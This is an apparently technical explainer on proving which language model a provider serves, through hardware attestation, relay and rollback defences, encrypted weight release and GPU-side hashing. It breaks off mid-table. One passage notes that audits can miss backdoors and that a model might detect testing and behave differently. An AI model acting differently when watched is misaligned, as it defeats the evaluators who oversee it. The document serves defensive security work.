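A developer could submit one model for testing and serve another. To address this, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside protected hardware and attaching the score to the model's hash. This also lets the developer keep the weights secret from the auditor and the auditor keep the test questions secret from the developer.

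1. In the optional preparation step, a protected machine receives the developer's encrypted model, decrypts it and makes a quantised copy. It hashes both versions and signs a statement containing the two hashes, which goes into a transparency log.
2. In the audit, the developer sends the quantised model to a fresh protected machine, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The machine runs the test and publishes a single overall result, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the quantised model and the test.
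3. When the model goes into service, another protected machine downloads these attestations. It hashes the model that the developer supplies and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model, prompt, response and audit result.

The written description includes the audit result in the attestation, but the pseudocode for that step lists only the hashes of the model and the test as signed data. A real implementation would have to sign the result too, or somebody could replace a bad score with a good one.

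The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU running the 16-bit model:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Nvidia L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
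| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The same calculation for the enclave gives about 48 times.

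Most of that difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support confidential computing, though they didn't build that version.

The audit score is for the quantised model. The preparation step proves that this model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit as a valid approximation for the full model, but their accuracy figures give some reason for caution. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the differences among the three CPU runs could easily be due to chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the enclave and the GPU is probably real.

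Quantisation may explain only part of the gap. The GPU run also used a different context size, and the enclave's accuracy rises to 57.4% if replies that the scoring program couldn't read are excluded. A provider could avoid the question by serving the quantised model that the auditor tested.

Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which makes the protected hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware so that each user can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra system receives the secret weights and questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

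Like any test of outputs, the audit covers only the prompts it uses, so it misses a backdoor that none of them triggers. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, even though its weights and hash are the same in both.

The hash becomes more useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. Operators can remove the hash from their lists of reference values, so machines running the model start to fail verification. If they kept the attestation reports, they can also work out which servers ran the model and which customers may have received its answers.

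## How does a remote user know that the checked machine is the one answering?

Suppose a hospital trusts a root hash for Gemma 4 31B and receives an attestation report containing the same hash. Before sending any patient notes, it also needs to know that a genuine processor signed the report, that the report is current, and that the machine described in the report is at the other end of the connection.

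The hospital should run the verifier itself or choose an independent party to run it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture separates the party that judges the evidence from the machine that produces it. If a provider judges its own reports and only shows customers a green tick, it can swap the model and still show the tick. A web page that checks the report in the customer's browser has a similar weakness if the provider serves the page.

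### Checking the report in order

The verifier first checks the signature on the report. On AMD machines, a key specific to the chip signs the report, and a chain of certificates links that key to AMD's root key. If the verifier didn't check this chain, it would accept a report that an impostor had signed with their own key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, recommends that the verifier keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one during a download. The verifier should also check whether AMD has revoked any certificate in the chain.

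The verifier next checks the firmware version. A genuine chip running old firmware may have a known flaw that lets the host interfere with protected memory, and the rest of its report could still look normal. The verifier therefore sets a minimum version and rejects anything older.

It also has to reject any machine whose report flags it as being in debug mode. Debug mode lets the host look inside a protected machine and may let it change the contents. A host that can make changes could wait for the loader to hash the right weights and then overwrite them.

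The verifier then checks the report for the nonce it sent, which stops a provider from reusing a saved one. The nonce has to come from the verifier, because a machine that chose the nonce itself could prepare reports in advance.

Verifiers sometimes omit this check. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a flaw in one of the example schemes for TPM quotes in Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier. The scheme checked the signature and the register values but never compared the nonce with the one it had sent. The omission was hard to notice because the scheme copied a nonce into its results. A byte-for-byte replay of a quote got a positive verdict until the researchers added a one-line patch and a policy rule.

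The verifier then compares the software measurements and the model hash with its reference values. It needs the measurements because an unapproved loader can report the expected hash while running a different model, and it needs the hash because an approved loader can run any model.

Sokolov tested several of these failures on an emulated TPM. The verifier flagged a changed model measurement, rejected an old quote as stale, and rejected a quote with a different answer attached. This shows only that the checks can work together in a simple setting, since a hash stood in for the model and the minimal verifier didn't check the manufacturer's certificates.

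### Relaying another machine's report

A report can pass all of these checks and still come from a machine other than the one answering. Suppose a provider runs the approved model on one server and a smaller model on 99 cheaper ones. A customer connects to one of the cheaper servers and sends it a nonce. That server forwards the nonce to the one running the approved model, receives a genuine, fresh report with the right model hash, and passes it to the customer. It then answers the customer's questions with the smaller model.

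This is a *relay attack*. *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that it works when a verifier checks the evidence and the measurements but not whether they belong to the machine at the other end of the session. The nonce doesn't prevent it, because the honest server will sign any nonce it receives.

An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't establish that the checked machine is the one answering. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, lets a server prove that it holds the key for a certificate naming the provider's domain. But the provider is the party suspected of swapping the model, and it can put a valid certificate on every server it owns.

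In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a version in which an outsider wants to read customers' requests. The outsider steals the service's certificate key, receives each request at their own server, and passes it on to the genuine service so that the customer gets the expected answer. A provider that wants to swap the model has an easier job because it only has to relay the report.

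*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes relaying from *diversion*, in which an attacker who has obtained another machine's attestation key redirects the customer to that machine. WhatsApp's AI service was open to this. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, auditors found that its attestation wasn't tied to processors under Meta's control, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD processor anywhere. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only listed chips, but a list supplied by the provider doesn't protect against a dishonest provider.

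### Putting the connection key in the report

The usual defence against relaying is to include the connection's key in the report:

1. When the protected machine starts, it generates a key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The machine puts a hash of the public key in the report's caller-supplied field, together with the nonce.
3. The customer's software opens a TLS connection. During the handshake (the opening exchange that sets up the encryption), the server proves that it holds the private key for the public key it presents.
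4. The customer's software compares this public key with the one in the report. If they differ, it sends nothing.

In the example above, the cheap server can still forward the honest server's report, but that report now contains the honest server's key. If the cheap server presents its own key, it won't match the one in the report. If it passes the encrypted traffic through to the honest server, the approved model produces the answer.

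*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described an early form of this for Intel's protected programs. Tinfoil does it for whole virtual machines. Browsers don't let a web page check which TLS key the server used, so in browsers Tinfoil encrypts the body of each request to a second key from the report. This encryption also lets a customer route requests through its own billing or login server, which can read the headers but not the prompts.

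The method assumes that the private key never leaves the protected machine. The verifier has to rely on the measured software to generate the key properly and keep it secret, just as it relies on that software for a model's hash in the same field. *AMD SEV-SNP* adds that an attacker who exploits the machine before it requests a report could make it put the attacker's key in that field.

It also assumes that the machine answers prompts itself. The key shows where the connection ends, which may not be where the model runs. A protected machine with the right key could forward each prompt to a cheap server and return the reply as its own. The handshake wouldn't reveal this, so whoever reviews the measured software has to make sure the software can't do this.

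### What if somebody steals the connection key?

In 2026 a dispute arose over the first assumption. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. The system's reports covered the server's temporary TLS key but not the particular connection, so anyone who extracted that key could run a different server with it and present the genuine machine's report. Extracting the key requires physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

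Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, say the problem is much wider. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, to analyse seven ways of linking a report to a TLS handshake. All seven allowed relaying, including those that combined the server's public key with a nonce. They want developers to attest after the handshake and include a value derived from a secret that only the connection's two ends share. One affected company, Privasys, switched in September.

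Their document is a working draft that argues for one design, and Sardar says a formal proof of the alternative is still in progress. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats relay attacks as less of a concern, stating that relaying against a well-bound session succeeds only if the server's private key or the attestation key leaks. The two positions are compatible, since in both the attack depends on a stolen key. This condition is less reassuring for model substitution, because the provider usually has physical access to the servers.

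A stolen key does less damage if it expires quickly. Gu and colleagues found that some designs keep the same key indefinitely, while Apple's and Alibaba's confidential AI services replace theirs periodically. Their own system, TLSLatch, attests each connection separately. In a TLS handshake, the server picks a new secret number y and sends the public value Y = g^y. A program inside the protected machine puts

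b = H(server role, group, Y)

in the report, where the group is the mathematical setting that the two sides agreed to use. The customer's computer calculates b from its own handshake and holds back all requests until it has verified a report containing the same value. A certificate key stolen last week is then no use for relaying, because each new connection has its own y.

TLSLatch still relies on the protected machine's kernel and TLS software to keep y secret. Sardar and colleagues did not include TLSLatch among the seven methods they analysed, but they argue that no binding can prevent relaying unless it includes a secret shared by both ends. Y does not meet that condition because it is public.

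### Services with many machines

A large service may have hundreds of model servers behind one address. If each has its own key, a customer may verify one server and then have the next request go to another. The customer's software could verify every server it connects to, but this adds delay and requires the provider to expose all of them. The servers could share one key, but then an attacker who extracts it from any of them can impersonate the whole service.

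Tinfoil uses a chain. The customer's software verifies the company's router, and the router verifies the model servers. Before it sends requests to a server, the router does the following:

1. It fetches the server's attestation report and checks the signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates.
2. It finds the latest release of the code repository assigned to that model, checks the release's signature and its entry in the transparency log, and reads the expected measurement.
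3. It compares that measurement with the one in the report and rejects the server if they differ.
4. It records the server's TLS key from the report and insists on that key for every request.

The router repeats these checks periodically and whenever a server's key changes.

The list that assigns a repository to each model is part of the router's program, so the router's measurement covers it. Tinfoil's unprotected systems can send the router information about which servers exist, but they can't reassign a model to another repository. To change the list so that requests for Kimi K2 go to a smaller model's repository, the company would have to release a new router with a different measurement.

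The customer therefore relies on the router's code to do work she would otherwise do herself. If a bug made the router skip the third step, her own verification would still succeed. She also relies on Tinfoil's releases, because her software takes the router's expected measurement from the company's published record. A customer who wants to approve changes before they take effect would have to keep a fixed set of accepted measurements and update it by hand.

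A remote user can get some evidence about the individual servers from the router. It publishes a page listing each model's repository, release, expected measurement and servers, and it adds a header to every answer naming the server that produced it. This evidence is only as reliable as the router's code. Tinfoil warns that customers may not be able to reach the model servers directly, though anyone can check the published releases offline.

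### Old versions that still pass

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, finds in April that it gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and publishes a corrected version. In a *rollback*, a server still runs the January model and can produce a genuine report with a fresh nonce and a hash that the developer signed. The nonce proves only that the model is running now, not that it is the latest version.

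The same can happen with the software around the model. Heise online reports that both companies that audited WhatsApp's service found no mechanism for checking that its protected software was up to date. An attacker could have kept using a version that auditors had once approved after somebody discovered a vulnerability in it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates this lack of freshness guarantees as high severity, as it does seven others of its 28 findings. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) discusses how Meta fixed the notable findings.

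A verifier can't tell from two hashes which version is newer. It needs a signed version number or date for each, and a rule about which ones to accept:

- A minimum version excludes everything older. It suits firmware, where newer versions normally include the earlier fixes.
- An expiry date makes each approval lapse unless somebody renews it.
- A revocation list excludes particular versions, such as a model with a newly discovered backdoor.
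- A latest-only rule, like the one in Tinfoil's router, excludes every earlier release.

Stricter rules make updates harder. A provider with 100 servers can't update them all at once, so a rule that accepts only the latest version takes some working servers out of service during each update. If the verifier accepts the old version for two more days, customers can't rule out during those days that the server answering them is running it.

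An AMD processor prevents the host from running firmware below a minimum version, but *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the host may still choose an older version above that minimum. The verifier should therefore set its own minimum no lower than the first version with the fixes it requires.

Revocation also works only if notice of it reaches the verifier. Tinfoil's client software can collect certificates and release records through the company's caching servers, which can withhold material but can't forge it. Withholding may be enough for a rollback, because the signature on an old release stays valid. If a verifier treats a missing revocation list as an empty one, anyone who can block the download can undo the revocation. Rejecting the machine when the list is missing or out of date is safer, but then a network fault can stop the service.

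### Releasing a decryption key only to approved machines

In everything described so far, the customer has to look at the report and refuse to continue. The owner of private weights has another option, which is to encrypt them and give the key only to machines that pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design written by an AI security company and the developer of Claude, sets it out like this:

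1. A *key management service* (KMS) holds the decryption key. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The protected machine opens a secure connection to the KMS, through programs on the untrusted host.
3. It sends an attestation report that includes a new, temporary public key.
4. The KMS verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected machine can decrypt it.

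A machine with an altered loader has a different measurement, so the KMS does not send the key and the encrypted weights stay unreadable. This blocks unapproved software even if no customer reads a report. The temporary key also prevents relaying, because a host that copies the reply can't decrypt it.

But the KMS only controls who can read one set of weights, so it can't stop a machine from running different ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, so that one program can serve many models without frequent changes. A provider could start this approved loader and give it an unencrypted open-weight model, or a small model encrypted with a key it holds, without ever requesting the expensive model's key from the KMS. If the provider owns the expensive model, as most closed developers do, it also controls the KMS policy.

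Key release therefore protects the model's owner from the host, but customers still need the model's hash in the report. If the measured settings contain the root hash of the approved weights, the KMS can release the key only to machines with those settings, and customers can check the same measurement.

The design's security depends on who controls the KMS. A cloud company's KMS is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights anywhere. An owner who runs a separate KMS avoids that risk but must verify reports correctly, which is difficult. The third option is to run the KMS inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the RAND Corporation's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this.

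Rollback is dangerous here too if the owner retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the KMS policy. An attacker can then start the old loader, obtain the key under that policy, and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They also advise keeping the KMS offline except when a machine needs to load a particularly risky model, and logging every use of the key.

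### Encryption that detects changes

Encrypting the weights doesn't necessarily reveal whether someone has altered them. Some ciphers flip each data bit wherever a secret stream of bits has a 1. Suppose eight bits of a weight are 01101001 and the stream is 11000101. The encrypted bits are 10101100. If the host flips the first encrypted bit, the machine decrypts the result to 11101001 and can't detect that the first bit was originally 0.

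Disk encryption normally uses a different kind of cipher, in which any change scrambles a block of 16 bytes, or eight weights at two bytes each. The host can't choose the result, so it can't turn one model into another this way. But it can damage the model, and the disk will return the scrambled weights without an error. The software that opens the disk can also add weaknesses. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, a common Linux format for encrypted disks. These vulnerabilities let an attacker with access to the disk extract data and modify its contents.

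*Authenticated encryption* adds a short tag calculated from the encrypted data and the secret key. The machine recalculates the tag when it decrypts, and rejects the data if the tags differ. A host without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered weights.

The tag shows that the data came from somebody with the key, but not that it is the approved model. A provider that holds the key can encrypt a different model and produce a valid tag for it. The host may also be able to restore an older encrypted copy, whose tags are still valid. Tinfoil warns that the writable disks it offers customers detect altered data but not the return of an earlier version. A root hash in the measured settings rules out both substitutions, because it matches only one set of weights.

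## Does the check still hold once the model is in accelerator memory?

The loader or dm-verity checks a large model's weights in the processor's memory. The server then copies them to an *accelerator*, a chip such as a GPU that has its own memory and does most of the model's arithmetic. The attested hash describes the running model only if the weights reach the accelerator unchanged and stay that way.

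The table follows the weights through a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 in its protected mode:

| Where the weights are | What stops the host from changing them | What the machine has hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Nothing | Nothing yet, though a root hash may already fix what the machine will accept |
| Protected processor memory | The processor's memory protection | The whole copy, or each block as it arrives |
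| Transfer buffer in ordinary memory | Authenticated encryption | Nothing that goes into a report |
| GPU memory | The GPU's own access controls | Usually nothing |

The transfer buffer exists because the H100 can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. When the GPU's driver starts inside the virtual machine, it agrees on secret keys with the GPU. To send weights, the driver encrypts them and puts them in memory that the host can see, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts them. If the host alters the data on the way, the transfer fails.

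With this protected session, a hash taken in processor memory also applies to the GPU's copy, provided the measured software sends the same bytes it hashed and the other end of the session is a genuine GPU with its protections on. If an operator attached an ordinary GPU instead, the host could change the weights in that GPU's memory without changing the processor's launch measurement.

### What a GPU's attestation covers

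A verifier also needs evidence from the GPU. An NVIDIA GPU that supports attestation has its own signing key and a certificate chain leading to NVIDIA. It signs measurements of its firmware and configuration. A verifier can use these signed measurements to check that the device is genuine, its firmware is an approved version and its protected mode is on.

**The GPU's attestation does not cover the weights.** Its measurements describe the device, which treats a model like any other data. Two GPUs with the same firmware and settings produce matching measurements even if one holds Gemma and the other Kimi K2. This is why PAL\*M's evidence lists the model's hash separately from the GPU token.

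A draft standard from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, makes the same division. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) puts GPU attestation in the layer of evidence about hardware and firmware, and covers the integrity of model weights separately, among its controls for AI workloads.

Verifying a model on a GPU therefore requires linked evidence from the processor and the GPU. The processor's report identifies the software in the virtual machine and, through it, the model's hash. That software (or the remote verifier) checks the GPU's report, and the protected session connects the two devices. The processor's report can still be valid if the software skips the GPU check, so a reviewer has to confirm that the measured code does not send weights to a GPU that fails the check.

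### Several linked accelerators

Kimi K2 takes up 554 gigabytes, so it would need seven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold it, not counting the memory for users' conversations. Providers split models this large across several GPUs, often eight in one server, and the GPUs exchange partial results as they produce each token.

For servers with eight H100s, NVIDIA offers a mode that gives all eight GPUs and the switches between them to a single virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection among the GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption on NVLink.

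If the processor sends each GPU its share of the weights, they travel only over the encrypted connection. The partial results still cross NVLink, so someone with physical access to an unencrypted link could in principle alter the model's answers without changing a weight. Some servers instead load the weights onto one GPU and copy them to the others over the same link, which exposes the weights too.

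Each GPU needs its own attestation. If a model is split evenly across eight GPUs and only seven are attested, the host may be able to change the weights on the eighth.

### Hashing the weights on the GPU

The GPU could also hash the copy it is about to run. This might be much faster than hashing on the CPU, because GPUs can hash many blocks at once. It would also suit servers that use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to move weights from storage straight into GPU memory. The CPU never holds the weights in such a transfer, so a loader running on it can't hash them.

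*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) implements such a system for NVIDIA GPUs. The system builds a Merkle tree over the model, using a separate GPU thread to hash each 8,192-byte block. The root hash goes into a signed statement of the kind Sigstore uses. A user who downloads the model recomputes the root hash on their own GPU and checks the signature.

PyTorch, which loaded the models in these tests, can scatter a model's layers across GPU memory. Sentry can copy the layers into one continuous area before hashing them, but for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, the copy used an extra 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model. Hashing the layers in place used only 54 extra megabytes and was usually the fastest method.

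The first of those two methods joins all the layers before dividing them into blocks, while the second starts a new block at each layer, so they will generally produce different hashes for the same model. Neither is the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. A developer who publishes a reference value for GPU hashing would have to say which method produced it.

Hashing GPT2-XL in place on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was up to 30 times faster than on the CPU with SHA-256, and 269 times faster with SHA-3. The gap is smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup with SHA-256 reached 52 times.

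These comparisons somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the data sequentially instead of using the processor's 64 cores in parallel. A tree hash spread over all the cores would probably have narrowed the gap.

Gan and Ghodsi say that hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If that is the SHA-3 time, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, a rate of roughly 90 gigabytes per second. At that rate, hashing 140 gigabytes would take under two seconds, compared with over four minutes at PAL\*M's hashing speed. The two-second estimate is extrapolated to a much larger model from GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters.

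The tests also used GPUDirect only in a compatibility mode that passes data through the processor's memory, so they don't show how the system performs when transfers bypass the processor.

Sentry's threat model covers tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory. It assumes that the user's own machine runs the check correctly. A customer of a remote provider can't assume this, because nothing in Sentry attests the program that computes the hash. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that protected GPUs could relax the assumption, but they didn't build that version.

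### Intel's proposal for attested GPU hashing

To add the missing attestation, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose, in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, hashing and running the model on the same GPU, inside a boundary that Intel TDX protects. They argue that this would remove the time-of-check gap between hashing the model on the CPU and using it on the GPU.

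The design also builds a Merkle tree. If a model is too large for one GPU's memory, the GPU loads and hashes one piece at a time. With four GPUs, each hashes its own share of the model, and the system combines the four results into one root hash. When fine-tuning changes only some layers, the system recomputes the affected branches and reuses the rest.

Some of this exists as code, and some of it needs hardware connections that the researchers treat as a future capability:

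| Part of the proposal | Status in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel's Xe GPUs | Written |
| A loader for PyTorch | Written, with sample code in the paper |
| Hardware attestation of the hashing | Depends on Intel TDX Connect |
| Protection of the check from tampering | Depends on Intel TDX Connect |

TDX Connect is Intel's specification for bringing accelerators inside a TDX virtual machine's trust boundary. It uses TDISP, an industry protocol, to set up a secure channel between the virtual machine and the device. A GPU outside that boundary can compute a correct hash of the weights, but hardware attestation doesn't cover the computation.

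The paper claims that the time for a 100-gigabyte check falls from minutes to seconds, and that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. However, its performance section is empty, and it doesn't report any measured hashing speeds or name a test machine.

The first claim is plausible. Spoczynski and Melara put the speed of the connection between processor and GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 100 gigabytes takes at least three seconds. The second claim would require hashing more than 1,000 gigabytes per second, over ten times the rate estimated above for Sentry. Memory speed alone doesn't rule out that rate, since they give 3,000 gigabytes per second for the fastest GPUs, but the GPU also has to compute the hashes.

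The sample loader doesn't close the time-of-check gap, because it reads the file, hashes those bytes on the GPU, and then has PyTorch load the model from disk again. It also marks the model as verified without comparing its hash with an expected value, unless the caller supplies keys for a signature check. The listing shows only the main functions, so the full program may do more, but a developer shouldn't copy the listing as it stands.

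### Changes after loading

Even if the right weights reach the GPU, the model can change while the server is running.

| Change | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Live update | The server replaces weights without restarting | A new hash in a run-time register |
| Swapped adapter | The server adds or changes a small file of extra weights | A hash of each adapter, recorded before use |
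| On-the-fly quantisation | The server rounds the weights as it loads them | The measured settings, or a hash of the GPU's copy |
| Exploited inference software | An attacker takes over the server and rewrites the model in memory | A check by software that the attacker doesn't control |
| Memory fault | Bits flip in the GPU's memory | Error-correcting memory, or another hash of the GPU's copy |

The first three are ordinary features of inference servers, and the measured software can record or block them. An attacker who exploits the server would skip the recording step.

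Hashing the weights again in GPU memory could help detect several of these changes, but the result would often differ from the published hash even if nobody had tampered with the model. A server that quantises a 16-bit file to 8 bits holds different bytes in memory from those in the file. Some servers also rearrange the weights to suit the GPU, or split one block of weights between two devices.

To allow for the conversion, an attested loader could hash the approved file, then hash the GPU's copy as soon as the conversion finishes. Later checks would use the second hash. A verifier would have to trust the loader's claim that the GPU's copy came from the approved file, and PAL\*M's quantisation evidence relies on similar trust.

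### Bit flips in GPU memory

*Rowhammer* is a fault in which heavy access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated it on a GPU in 2025, in an attack they called GPUHammer. On an RTX A6000, a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to less than 1%.

A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and flipping one bit of the exponent can make a weight thousands of times larger. The weight 0.5, for example, has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first of them gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768. Calculations that use the weight then produce huge values, which can swamp the other values in its layer. Flips in the last bits of the fraction do much less damage.

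Neither a load-time hash nor dm-verity detects a bit flip in GPU memory after the model has loaded. Hashing the GPU's copy again would detect it, but the server may already have given wrong answers by then.

The usual protection is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit. It would have corrected the flips that the Toronto researchers produced. They found that turning it on slowed machine-learning work on the A6000 by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. A verifier who cares about memory faults should find out whether ECC is on.

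The attacker in these tests ran a program on the same GPU as the victim. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer's virtual machine a whole GPU. The researchers saw no bit flips on an A100, which uses a different type of memory, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that GPUs with that memory are immune.

### AttestLLM: checking a few layers at a time

One way to detect changes made after loading is to keep checking the model while it runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this on phones and similar devices, to let a device maker stop resellers from replacing its approved model.

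The protected area on such a device typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far too little for a language model. AttestLLM enlarges it with a hypervisor and checks a random sample of layers. Before shipping the device, the maker adjusts each layer slightly so that it contains a secret *watermark*, a string of bits that only somebody with the right key can decode. The check works as follows:

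1. A timer in the protected area requests a check after the model has produced a set number of tokens, such as 50 or 200.
2. The device copies a few randomly chosen layers into the protected area.
3. The protected program gives each layer a secret stored input and decodes the watermark from the output.
4. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

If a model has n layers, of which an attacker has altered t, and each check samples k layers, the chance of escaping r checks is

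P = (C(n − t, k) ÷ C(n, k))^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each check samples four. An attacker who replaces the whole model can't escape the first check. One who alters a single layer escapes each check with probability 28/32, or 87.5%, so it takes 23 checks to reach a 95% chance of detection. With a check every 200 tokens, the device would have produced 4,600 tokens by then.

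The formula also assumes that the check detects every altered layer it samples. A hash check would, but a watermark check only tests whether the secret bits still decode correctly, and a small, targeted edit might leave them all intact.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 1 to 15 billion parameters, quantised to 8 or 4 bits. They report that the right models always passed and that the system resisted attempts to forge watermarks or swap in similar models. Its added delay was 62 times smaller than that of the best earlier system, and its extra energy use was 30 times smaller, but the size of the remaining overhead can't be calculated from these ratios alone.

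The design requires a trusted operating system on the device, which helps the hypervisor detect changes to the memory pages holding the model. Without that help, an attacker could submit the watermarked layers for checking and run a different model. Cloud customers usually want protection from an operator who controls the host, so they would need another way to confirm that the sampled layers are the ones in use.

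### EXIA: recording every later input

A machine can record everything that enters the protected program after it starts, instead of examining the model repeatedly. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, bases this approach on the observation that attacks which corrupt a program's memory start with an unexpected write from outside. If a verifier can confirm that every write was expected, she can rule out those attacks.

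A component with more privileges than the protected program hashes each input before passing it to the program. It adds the hash to a running record, much as a TPM extends a register. An attacker who takes over the program therefore can't erase the record of the input that let them in. The user computes the same record from the inputs she sent and compares it with the one returned with the answer.

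If the host has slipped in another input or changed the order, the two records differ and she rejects the answer.

A model file is also an external input, so this kind of record could cover the first load, later updates and adapters together. The user would need the files or their hashes to calculate the expected value.

She would also need to know every other input. Huang and colleagues limit the current version to programs whose inputs the verifier knows, such as a training job on public data or a service with one user. Groups can use it if they share their inputs with each other. In an ordinary chat service, thousands of customers send private prompts to the same server, so none of them can reconstruct the full record.

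GPUs raise a similar problem. If the GPU is outside the protected program, each result it returns counts as an input to that program, and a user can't predict those results without running the model. Treating the GPU as part of the protected environment would avoid this problem but leave the GPU's own memory out of the record.

The prototypes run on AMD SEV-SNP and on Penglai, a research system for RISC-V processors. Recording inputs added 0.5% to the time to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For inference with two small image-recognition networks, the overhead ranged from 0.5% to 18.3%, depending on the network and the number of images processed at once. Even the GPT-2 is several hundred times smaller than the models that large providers serve.

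EXIA doesn't prevent a legitimate input from triggering a bug. If the user's own prompt crashes the program, Huang and colleagues count that as a reliability problem, because the host didn't cause it. This gap matters more on a shared server, where one customer could use a prompt to attack the others. EXIA also doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels or speculative execution flaws.

### MITRE's draft for continuous attestation

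Spina and colleagues say that most attestation checks a machine at a single point, typically boot, and assumes that nothing changes afterwards. Their draft, published for comment in May 2026 and written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, describes a framework for repeating the check throughout a machine's life. It divides the evidence into three layers:

- the platform, meaning the processor, any GPUs and their firmware
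- the image, meaning the application as it was before it started
- the running state of the kernel and the application's processes.

A component called the *appraiser* compares the evidence with expected values and marks each layer as pass, alert or fail. The customer's organisation can act on a bad result, for example by cutting off the machine's access to decryption keys.

The appraiser runs inside the protected environment or next to it, and only the signed result leaves the machine. According to Spina and colleagues, this is because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, too much to send out at every interval, and because the raw evidence could expose private details of the customer's software.

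Under this arrangement, customers have to trust a judgement made on the same machine that is being checked. This can still work if the appraiser has more privileges than the software it checks and the hardware attests the appraiser itself. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the machine could keep publishing passing results.

The framework lets operators start with the platform layer and add the other layers later. A provider could therefore run continuous attestation that checks the firmware but never the model. Customers would need to ask which layers the attestation covers and whether the evidence includes the weights in GPU memory.

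The draft sets requirements for other people's systems, so it isn't evidence that a particular product detects model swaps. An open-source reference implementation is planned after the review.

Checks at predictable times can also be evaded. At 32 gigabytes per second, a server's operator could replace 80 gigabytes of weights in about two and a half seconds. An operator who knew the next check was ten minutes away could run a cheaper model in the meantime and restore the approved one in time to pass.

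Checking at random times makes it harder to swap models between checks without being caught. If the wrong model is in memory 10% of the time, each check has a 10% chance of finding it, and 29 independent checks have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once. With an average of ten minutes between checks, that takes nearly five hours. The calculation assumes that the software swapping the models can't tell when a check is coming or give the checker a spare copy of the right weights.

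## What must be trusted, and how have those parts failed?

A customer who checks an attestation report carefully still relies on parts that she can't check. For example, if the processor signs false measurements, every hash will still match. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A guarantee about which model is running also depends on the keys that certify those parts and the machines that build them.

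### The layers

| Layer | What the customer assumes | What happens to the model check if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
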